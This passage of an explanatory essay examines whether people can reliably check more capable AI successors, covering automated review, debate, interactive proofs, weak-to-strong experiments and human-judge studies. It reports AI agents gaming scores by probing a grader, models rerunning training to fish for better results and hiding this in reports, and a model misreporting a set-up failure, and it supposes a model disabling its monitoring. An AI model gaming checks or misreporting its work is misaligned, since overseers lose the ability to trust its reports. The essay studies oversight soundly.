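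Catching a third of the bugs that people miss, as the automated reviewer does, is not enough to make up for the growth in code. Suppose there is eight times as much code, each line is as likely as before to contain a bug, and people catch the same share of bugs. Even with the automated reviewer, about 5.3 times as many bugs would get through as before the growth. To keep the number steady, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight of the bugs that people miss. The actual increase may be smaller if Claude now makes fewer mistakes per line than people did, or larger if human reviewers have less time. Anthropic's staff disagree about quality, but many think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026.

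The estimate also covers only bugs that caused an incident and that people later traced. A flaw that gave a new model the wrong aims might cause no incident for a long time. The automated reviewer may share blind spots with the related model that wrote the code.

Automated code review can approve every change without a person having examined anything, so it is not a human checkpoint on its own. It can contribute to one if people use it to find problems but examine the evidence and make the decision themselves. If they see only that a change was approved, they are relying on the automated reviewer and need some reason to think its judgement is good.

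AI judgement enters the process well before people receive a finished model. Researchers already use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, grade answers and carry out safety training, according to Toner and colleagues. The companies' figures on how well AI does research also depend partly on AI judges. To check such a judge without redoing all its work, people can give it cases where they already know the answer, as Anthropic did with its 127 good decisions.

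Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for a company's whole system of oversight. Researchers would tell an AI to sabotage experiments or plant hidden weaknesses in code, then count how many of its attempts the system caught. This could show whether automated review works against an AI that is deliberately trying to get past it, but researchers would have to run the test in an isolated copy of the company's systems, where the AI might behave differently. The test also would not show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

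Another of the 14 measures in their paper compares the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects at different levels of human review. This comparison could be misleading, because engineers probably look hardest at the riskiest changes. Reviewed code might then end up with as many defects as unreviewed code even if review had removed most of its original defects, and a company might wrongly conclude that it could do without the reviewers. Assigning similar changes to different levels of review at random would make the comparison fairer.

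Chan and colleagues consider that comparison the hardest of their oversight measures for companies to carry out. They suggest starting with how researchers spend their time, how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems may do with each level of human approval, including none. A company that listed those permissions for merging code, starting a training run and deploying a new model could see which steps still require a person's approval.

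## Whether checking a system is easier than building it

Reviewers who did not build a model could still judge it if checking takes much less skill and effort than building. Someone who can't design a lock can still tell whether a key opens it. A precise version of this idea from computer science is the main theoretical reason to expect a competent verifier. But it applies where people can state exactly what counts as a correct answer, so it is a better guide to mathematics than to the behaviour of a new model.

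### A puzzle that is easier to check than to solve

Suppose a panel has four switches, A, B, C and D, and a lamp lights only when their settings meet all these conditions:

- A is on, or B is on, or C is off.
- A is off, or C is on, or D is on.
- B is off, or C is off, or D is off.
- A is off, or B is on, or D is off.

Suppose somebody proposes turning A and C on and leaving B and D off. Anyone can confirm in a few seconds that this setting meets every condition, while finding a solution may mean trying all 16 settings. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, but checking one against 400 such conditions still takes at most 1,200 looks at a switch. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT, short for satisfiability with three switches in each condition.

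Checking is this easy only when the claim is that a solution exists. If someone claims instead that no setting lights the lamp, they can't show this by pointing to one setting, and nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such puzzle. Claims that a model is safe often have this second form, so one good action can't establish them, though one bad action can refute them.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. The general claim that checking is easier than finding rests on P being different from NP, which nobody has proved. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow says he firmly believes that they differ but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), a post on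 Computational Complexity, a blog he co-writes. He adds that if P equals NP, the algorithm might still be too slow to use, and that if they differ, existing programs might still handle the cases people care about. So even a proof that they differ would not guarantee that checking is easier in any particular practical case.

For more than two decades, many researchers assumed an even wider gap. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, each extra switch multiplies the work of solving the hardest 3-SAT puzzles by at least some fixed factor, so that n switches take time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October 2026 with an algorithm found by its AI. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times

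n × log log n ÷ √(log n).

This exponent keeps growing, but it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n. The assumed gap between checking a solution and finding one has narrowed but remains, because the time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which Anthropic published as *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither result speeds up every problem in NP. For example, the best methods for planning a travelling salesman's route are no faster than before.

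The refutation also makes no difference to puzzles that anyone could write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. A month later, Anthropic proved that a gap exists in an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but P versus NP itself remains open.

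### Questioning a stronger prover

A judge can sometimes test a claim without understanding the reasons for it. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look the same to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green.

1. The judge shows the balls, one in each hand.
2. The judge puts them behind their back, tosses a coin, and swaps them if it lands heads.
3. The judge shows the balls again and asks whether they have changed places.

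A prover who sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the judge still cannot see the colours but has excellent evidence that they differ. The test works only if the prover cannot see the coin and the judge keeps track of the swaps.

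This is a simple interactive proof, a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. A theorem shows that a fast verifier can use this method to check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it took an astronomical time. One such claim is that a switch puzzle has no solution, for which no general method of writing a short proof is known.

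The theorem doesn't carry over directly to AI because, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate*, it assumes a computation specified in full mathematical detail. Whether each passage of a long contract is correct depends on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. Researchers represent such judgement as an oracle, which the verifier can consult but not look inside, and they want methods that rarely consult it.

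Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is one such method. It uses two AI provers with opposing claims. Suppose A's claim is that a calculation with about a million steps comes to 7, and B's is that it doesn't.

1. A states the intermediate result at the halfway point.
2. If B disputes that result, they look for the error in the first half. If B accepts it, they look in the second half.
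3. They divide the disputed part again, and after 20 rounds a single step is left.
4. The judge checks that step. If it is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A does.

The judge does one step of work instead of a million. If the last step requires human judgement, the judge asks a person about that step alone.

Chen and colleagues stress that debate requires both provers to be equally capable and one to be truthful, and they doubt that either condition is realistic. If A lies and B can't find the error, B may send the judge to a step that is correct. A dishonest debater can try to cause this by building an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. Researchers call this problem the obfuscated arguments problem.

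These demands are hard to meet in a line of successors. People may have good reason to trust an older model as the opponent of a new one, but it is less capable and could miss the new model's errors. Two copies of the new model are equally capable, but people are partly trying to find out whether that model is truthful.

### Rewinding a model instead of trusting its opponent

Chen and colleagues show that one prover can be enough if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share ε of the human judgements behind it change. A wrong result must then rest on many wrong judgements, and spot checks will probably find one. If more than a share ε are wrong, the chance that t random checks miss them all is at most

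(1 − ε)ᵗ.

With ε at five per cent, 90 checks bring this below one per cent, whether the task involves ten thousand judgements or ten million. The method fails without robustness. If one wrong judgement in a million could reverse the result, the verifier would have to check almost all of them, and earlier work proved that no method of questioning can avoid this in general.

Spot checks also require the prover to commit to one version of its work. Otherwise, a prover that receives the questions one after another can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) solves this by saving and restoring the model's state, which is impossible with a human witness.

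1. The model carries out the task and fixes a long record of its work, including the human judgements it relied on. It doesn't send the record.
2. The verifier saves the model's state and asks for one entry.
3. The verifier restores the saved state, so that the model has no memory of the question, and asks for another entry.
4. After enough questions, the verifier tests whether the entries fit a valid calculation and asks people about a small random sample of the judgements.

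Since the model cannot see the verifier's other questions, its answers have to come from one fixed record. An honest model always passes. A model with a wrong result passes at most one time in three, however much computing power it has, and four separate runs reduce that limit to one in 81. The method doesn't depend on the model being truthful or on cryptography. Guan and colleagues count avoiding cryptography as an advantage now that AI is overturning assumptions about which problems are hard.

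The researchers tried the method on a simple task, deciding by majority vote which digit a handwritten image shows when each vote comes from a small classifier that sees only six pixels. With 67 million votes, the verifier consulted the classifier about 80 times and took an eighth as long as counting every vote. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count. The test shows that the procedure runs, but only on an easy case. The researchers had selected images with clear majorities, and they note that the verifier could have estimated such a vote by sampling, without a prover.

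Rewinding suits a company that checks a model on its own computers before using it. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere the verifier does not also restore, so it would not cover an agent with access to the internet or a shared codebase. The guarantee also covers only robust results. Whether a model is safe may depend on what it does in one rare situation, in which case a small share of the judgements determines the result.

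### Checkers who make mistakes

In all these procedures, the verifier carries out each check correctly. People get tired and misread things. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for this with two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the check, as the person actually performs it, with a probability of at most

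1 − c(1 − q).

The person multiplies these probabilities over successive checks and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen limit, such as five per cent. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. The chance of accepting a false claim then stays below the limit, whatever strategy the AI uses. The guarantee that a true claim will be accepted weakens with every extra check, because each one gives the AI another chance to answer badly and the person another chance to make a mistake.

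Multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, suits this approach well. To test whether A × B = C, the reviewer picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. For tables with 100 rows and columns, one test takes 30,000 multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a million. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five such tests keep the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 per cent and accept a correct one at least 91 per cent of the time. One full recalculation with the same total effort does not meet the five per cent limit, because the reviewer is too likely to make a mistake. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each check is. If the full recalculation were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, it would also meet the limit.

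In their other, less encouraging example, an organiser wants to confirm that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and each check tests one at random. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, each check has a one per cent chance of testing it. With a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, meeting the five per cent limit on accepting a faulty schedule takes 332 passed checks in a row, by which point the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes is practically zero. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice. Random checks save work only when a false claim has errors in many places or, as with the matrices, when each check can detect an error anywhere.

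The study had no human participants, so c is an assumption. It also has to hold against an AI that gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely, so an average success rate from ordinary reviewers would not establish it.

### What a machine can check

In mathematics, AI is finding answers faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote the next day, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), that the model had solved under ten per cent of the problems it was given. He thought that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. By then, OpenAI was withdrawing three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after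 releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which every step of a proof has to follow from the axioms by fixed rules. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks the steps. People who trust the kernel don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or read the proof themselves. The kernel would reject a proof if a sign error broke the argument.

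The other 55 per cent, or about 400 manuscripts, need human readers. At two weeks each, one expert would need about 15 years to read them. Such reading has always been hard. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some celebrated results in his own field and trusted their authors and other readers. As a student in 1985, he checked every step of a difficult manuscript but could not answer when his adviser asked for the idea behind the proof. A reviewer can therefore confirm that an argument is correct without gaining the understanding that would help with the next one.

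Even with a machine-checked proof, someone has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Szeider did this for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The difference was harmless because the weaker bound also refutes the hypothesis, but no proof checker could have decided that, since it depends on what people wanted to know.

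Amin would extend this kind of checking to programs that rewrite themselves. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change and supplies a proof that the change meets a stated policy. A gate accepts the change only if the proof is valid, and this gate should be small and mechanical. In Amin's working example, the program is an interpreter, which runs other programs, and the policy is that a change may add new behaviour but must not alter existing behaviour. The gate accepts a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "2 3 4" gives 24, while "+ 1 2" still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists.

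The system can also change the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up, and the kernel that checks the proofs stays outside the system. This avoids the Löbian obstacle as Weaver's machine could, by checking each finished proof instead of trusting whatever a successor will prove. The check works because the policy is precise and the proof covers the whole change. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can work.

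A company that trains a successor has no comparable policy to check it against. Training changes weights throughout the model, and a more capable successor is supposed to behave differently. A rule that all existing behaviour must stay the same would block improvements as well as dangerous changes.

### What people would have to check about a successor

A program can test whether a proof is valid because "valid" has an exact meaning. There is no agreed specification for the claim "this model will act as we intend". Such a specification would have to settle whose intentions count, what the model should do when they conflict, and which situations the claim has to cover, including ones that nobody has imagined. The table compares claims for which the remaining doubt is increasingly hard to remove.

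| Claim | Who or what can check it | What remains in doubt after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| This proof is valid | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| This matrix product is correct | A person or program, with random tests | A small chance of error that people can calculate |
| This code passes its tests | A program | Cases that the tests leave out |
| This contract review matches expert judgement | Experts who spot-check it, if the result is robust | Mistakes that the experts share |
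| This model will act as we intend | Nobody, for lack of a specification | What the claim requires, as well as whether it is true |

Zhang and colleagues limit their theorems in a similar way. The guarantees cover claims that are definitely true or false and that a person can test piece by piece. They exclude contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input, and a claim about a successor's future conduct usually involves both. Logic also limits what any general method can establish about programs, but the missing specification would be a problem even without those limits, because even a perfect checker needs a standard to check against.

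An incomplete specification also runs into Goodhart's law. If the goal is to light a lamp, any setting that lights it is a real solution. But when people can only check for something close to what they want, a more powerful search will find more answers that pass the check but aren't any good. Easy checking then helps the builder of a bad successor as much as it helps the reviewer.

Supporters of human checks can reply that a verifier only has to rule out gross failures, which doesn't require a full account of good behaviour. An inspector can ground an aircraft with a cracked wing without being able to describe the ideal aircraft. People who disagree about much else could agree that a model must not disable its own monitoring, copy itself to outside computers or help to kill large numbers of people. Checking a model against a short list of prohibitions is much easier than answering an open-ended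 question about its intentions.

How much easier checking is depends on whether a failure is gross because it is frequent or because its consequences are severe. If a model behaves badly in more than five per cent of situations, 90 random checks have at least a 99 per cent chance of including a bad case, provided that reviewers can recognise one. But a failure with severe consequences can be extremely rare. A model might disable its monitoring only once, when it was sure to succeed. Finding that case is like finding the single requirement that a schedule breaks, except that nobody can list all the situations to check. "The model will never do this" is also a claim that no bad case exists, which is harder to check than a claim that one does. Bad cases can be difficult to recognise, too. In Yudkowsky's story of the malaria cure, the dangerous component had a harmless name and an explanation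 nobody could follow.

People can avoid part of this difficulty by checking the model's surroundings instead of its intentions. "This computer has no network connection" is a precise claim that engineers can verify without knowing the model's aims. If it is true, it directly rules out some gross failures. But a company that wants a model to help build its successor has to let the model's code, training data or advice leave the computer, and reviewers then have to judge that work.

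## What experiments show about weaker judges of stronger models

Researchers can test how well people judge a more capable model's work by giving a weaker judge questions whose answers are already reliably known and counting how often the judge gets them right. The judge may be a non-expert or a small model standing in for people. So far, weaker judges have done well when they had information the stronger model lacked or could inspect how that model worked, and badly when they had little besides its answer to judge by.

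### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used existing models to simulate human supervision of superhuman AI. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and labeled examples, often wrongly, and a larger model then trained on those labels. The larger model may outperform the small one because it already has some knowledge of the task and needs the labels mainly to identify which task to do.

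Researchers score the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct labels rather than the teacher's. Suppose the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 70 per cent after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so it scores 0.5. A student that is only as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

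This experiment is about teaching, so it bears only indirectly on whether people can judge a finished model. If a strong model can learn the right behaviour from flawed labels, the people who train it don't need perfect judgement. But calculating the score requires the correct answers, which people would lack for a model that had surpassed them. They could use a method that had worked on smaller models, but they couldn't use the score to check whether it had worked on the stronger one.

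### Claude's attempt at the problem

Claude agents worked on this problem in Anthropic's April 2026 project and designed every experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with four billion. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best result was 0.23. One of the methods trained the strong model to write critiques that would help its weak teacher.

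Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the two researchers' student would be right 64.6 per cent of the time and the agents' student 79.4 per cent. People helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

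The methods did not work equally well on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, corrects the labels accordingly and trains the student on them. It then uses the student's answers to improve the estimates, and repeats. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account gives it a score of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial is therefore poor evidence about how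 the best method would perform at that scale.

Wen and colleagues also had to judge the agents' work. They report that they could still understand the ideas and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They didn't measure this, but it suggests that, for research with a single measure of success, checking the work was easier than producing it.

The researchers couldn't rely on the measure alone, because the agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and had the student pick that answer without using the teacher. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring system by submitting predictions, changing one and submitting again. If the score went up, the new answer was right.

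None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Tests on less familiar questions didn't expose all the shortcuts, because some also worked on those questions. Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and concluded that people must inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

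### People questioning a chatbot

Experiments with human judges come closer to what happens at a human checkpoint. In an encouraging early study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants who did well may simply have answered what they already knew and trusted the chatbot with the rest.

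Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of the questions, and the chatbot is right about 75 per cent of the rest. Together they will get 80 per cent right, even if the person never evaluates anything the chatbot writes. This advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person knows, so it wouldn't help people judge a much more capable successor.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In their first experiment, 192 people guessed the answers to four questions each, discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. In the second, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions each. They saw an answer written by OpenAI's GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4,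 of things to look up to help them check its answer. Participants in both experiments knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

| Who answered | What help they had | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 192 people | None | 55% |
| The same people | A conversation with the chatbot | 71% |
| The chatbot | None | 75% |
| Freelancers | GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| Freelancers | The same, plus GPT-4's list of things to look up | 73% |
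| 10 other freelancers | Online research only | 73% |
| GPT-4 | None | 75% |

Anyone who accepted the AI's answer every time would have scored 75 per cent. The freelancers each did about 16 hours of research and scored no better.

In the first experiment, the judges did worse when the chatbot was wrong, and catching its errors is what a judge is for. Each of the 192 people had one case in which the chatbot's original answer was incorrect. Only 72 of them, or 38 per cent, still reached the right answer, which is worse than a coin toss. Given their overall accuracy, they must have been right about 82 per cent of the time when the chatbot was right.

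The participants weren't completely credulous. With the average shift in confidence, someone who began undecided would have become about 82 per cent confident in the chatbot's answer when it was right and 69 per cent confident when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that in 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had argued for the correct answer this time. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions is unlikely to work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

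In the second experiment, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. The bias persisted when the researchers offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

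The experiment doesn't show how much this bias reduced accuracy, because the ten freelancers who never saw GPT-4's answer did about as well on average as those who did. But two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Luck would rarely produce such a wide spread among ten equally good reviewers. A company might therefore gain more from choosing its reviewers carefully than from giving them extra AI help.

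A company's reviewers may also be biased before they begin. Recchia and colleagues note that these reviewers would probably expect a powerful model to be competent, and that their employer would prefer a favourable result. If the model then described itself as safe, they might look mainly for evidence that it was.

### Debate, critique and mixed teams

Debate is supposed to counter this by having a second model argue the other side. According to Recchia and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debates than with a single model arguing for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

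In those comparisons, however, the experimenters made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted it was bound to do badly. Companies would normally use a model that gives its own answer, which may be right far more often. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested advisers of this kind, with weak models as judges, and found no consistent overall advantage for debate. Debate made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

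Recchia and colleagues' first experiment had a similar result. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the chatbot. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, which was not a significant difference. But they were clearly more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, debate could still be useful at a human checkpoint even if it didn't raise average accuracy, because approving an unsafe model could do far more harm than the delay from wrongly refusing a safe one.

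The evidence on critique is weaker. In the second experiment, GPT-4's list of things to look up was a form of critique, since it was meant to help people find faults in GPT-4's answer. The list didn't help overall, and it made the first of two groups of participants slightly less accurate. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have worked.

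Models can also be worse at finding faults than at doing the task. Sinha and colleagues (2025), whom Recchia and colleagues cite, found that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one. To show the fault, the models had to find an input on which the program failed. That can take a search of its own, even though checking a solution should in theory be no harder than finding one.

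Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together also tended to reduce performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content. Approving a more capable successor is a decision involving a stronger AI, and both conditions were associated with losses. However, the average loss was not evident in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

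Leaving the decision to an AI judge has its own problems. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and could be more so. A company that uses its best model as a verifier can't assume that greater ability will make it fairer. Pu, Gao and colleagues note in their survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that when systems repeatedly revise themselves, the scores used to accept a change can rise while accuracy by an outside standard falls.

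### Grading research by hand

A research project is very different from a question with two possible answers, because the reviewer may have to decide what a good result would be. Epoch AI tested six models on this kind of work, using 11 tasks from its staff's own jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff then graded the output by the standard they would apply to a colleague.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it, but Epoch's reviewers recognised a mistake in the set-up.

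Hong describes a second round in November, in which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short of Epoch's standard. Models still had trouble picking out the key findings of research, and they rated their own output above better work by people. An AI judge with these weaknesses might overlook an important warning in a long safety report, or rate its own analysis above a human reviewer's.

Epoch's reviewers also found exaggerated claims in a test of whether AI can do original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a model. The benchmark was a recently published technique that neither model had seen. After allowing for extra training time, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains.

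Both models nevertheless made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score, which can easily pass for an improvement. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own reruns at all.

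The reviewers caught this, but they had to check every result and read the models' records of their work. That is a good sign for human review, since the models had presented their work misleadingly. However, the models' work fell well short of what experts could do, and the experts already knew what a good result looked like, so they were not judging a researcher better than themselves.

### How the task changes as models improve

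Improving models also make it harder for a judge to add anything. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *s* the share of those right answers that the judge accepts, and *d* the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects. The judge's overall accuracy is

*as* + (1 − *a*)*d*.

The judge is more accurate than the model only if the errors it corrects, (1 − *a*)*d*, outnumber the right answers it rejects, *a*(1 − *s*). In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people corrected errors on about 9 per cent of all questions but rejected right answers on about 13 per cent. If the chatbot had been right 99 per cent of the time and people had still corrected 38 per cent of its errors, they would have improved on its accuracy only by rejecting fewer than about one in 260 of its right answers.

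Reviewers of a very reliable model therefore have good reason to defer to it, even though its few remaining errors may be the dangerous ones. A company can avoid this by judging its reviewers on how many serious faults they catch, and accepting more false alarms. To measure how many they catch, the company has to plant faults, as in the sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose, and someone would have to be able to design faults like those a more capable model might produce.

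There are other signs that the range of work people can judge is shrinking. The knowledge that helped people in Bowman and colleagues' study becomes less useful as models learn more. Wen and colleagues expect AI agents that do research to produce ideas people find hard to verify if companies reward the agents only for results. They suggest training the agents to make their work easier to understand, which could slow this shrinking.

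The debate experiments are a little more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which judges did no worse when the debaters were more capable, and more capable judges did better. But the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. A successor's judges would also have to assess harder problems.

These studies differ too much in their questions and judges to show how fast the range is shrinking, and none followed the same judges through several generations of models. They also provide little evidence about models that try hard to mislead people. Fable 5 left its reasons for the reruns in notes its reviewers could read, but a model that expected people to read its notes might leave those reasons out.

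## What a passed test shows about later behaviour

Even reviewers who recognised every fault on sight would see only what a model does during the review. When they approve it, they expect it to behave the same way once many more people use it for many more things. The number of trials limits how confident they can be, but the trials' resemblance to real use matters more.

### How much ten thousand clean trials prove

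Suppose a model fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, whatever happened before. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p that makes this chance five per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a model passes a large number of trials, n, without a failure, people can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is three in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail 300 times a day. The true number may be zero, but showing that it is below one a day would take three million trials without a failure.

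Yudkowsky accepted this kind of reasoning as long as the trials are independent draws from one distribution. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky trusted no statistical guarantees, and Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them "to do what the guarantee actually says". He would have been happy with an AI that was 99.99999 per cent reliable, which by the rule of three would take 30 million trials without a failure to establish. But he doubted that testing could establish even 90 per cent reliability for a superintelligence.

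### When the conditions change

Yudkowsky objected that 10,000 runs in simulation followed by one in the real world are not 10,001 draws from the same distribution. Greater capability also changes the conditions, even if the world stays the same, because the system can now do things it could not do during the tests. He compared this to the human brain, which had worked millions of times in the environment where it evolved, but that environment had no high-fructose corn syrup.

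Steinhardt replied that brains cope with change rather well. If a surgeon removes one part, the rest keeps working, and hardly any decision depends on a single place. He took this as support for his view that a system too fragile to handle change would never become powerful. Yudkowsky granted that a system built to withstand many disturbances will also withstand some that nobody planned for, but he still expected the move to superintelligence to alter many things that had never varied before.

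A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this dispute. Let u be the share of uses that are of a kind the tests did not cover. The trials put no limit on how often the model fails in those cases, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is

(1 − u) × 3/n + u.

If one per cent of situations are unfamiliar (u = 1%), 10,000 clean trials are consistent with up to about 10,300 failures a day, instead of 300. This assumes the worst case, in which the model fails in every unfamiliar situation. A million clean trials of the same kind would only lower the limit to just over 10,000. If the model handles 99 out of 100 unfamiliar situations, the limit after 10,000 clean trials is about 400.

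Steinhardt's argument is a reason to expect something like the lower figure. It is more convincing for a model's abilities than for its aims, since a model with the wrong aims may still work well.

The model can also change after the test. Many AI systems now store memories and add to their own tools and instructions as they work. Pu and colleagues note in their survey that even harmless further training or accumulated experience can weaken a model's safety. They add that earlier test results may no longer apply if a system revises the procedure it uses to improve itself.

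### Where small steps help

Gradual progress keeps the share of unfamiliar situations small. If each generation brings 1 per cent of new situations, and reviewers add these to their tests before the next generation arrives, the untested share stays at about 1 per cent. If they leave the tests unchanged for ten generations, it grows to nearly 10 per cent. Reviewers also see how each model handles situations that were new to it, which gives them some evidence about how the next will do. People can then test Steinhardt's claim about robustness repeatedly, and this is the best argument for expecting test results to carry over.

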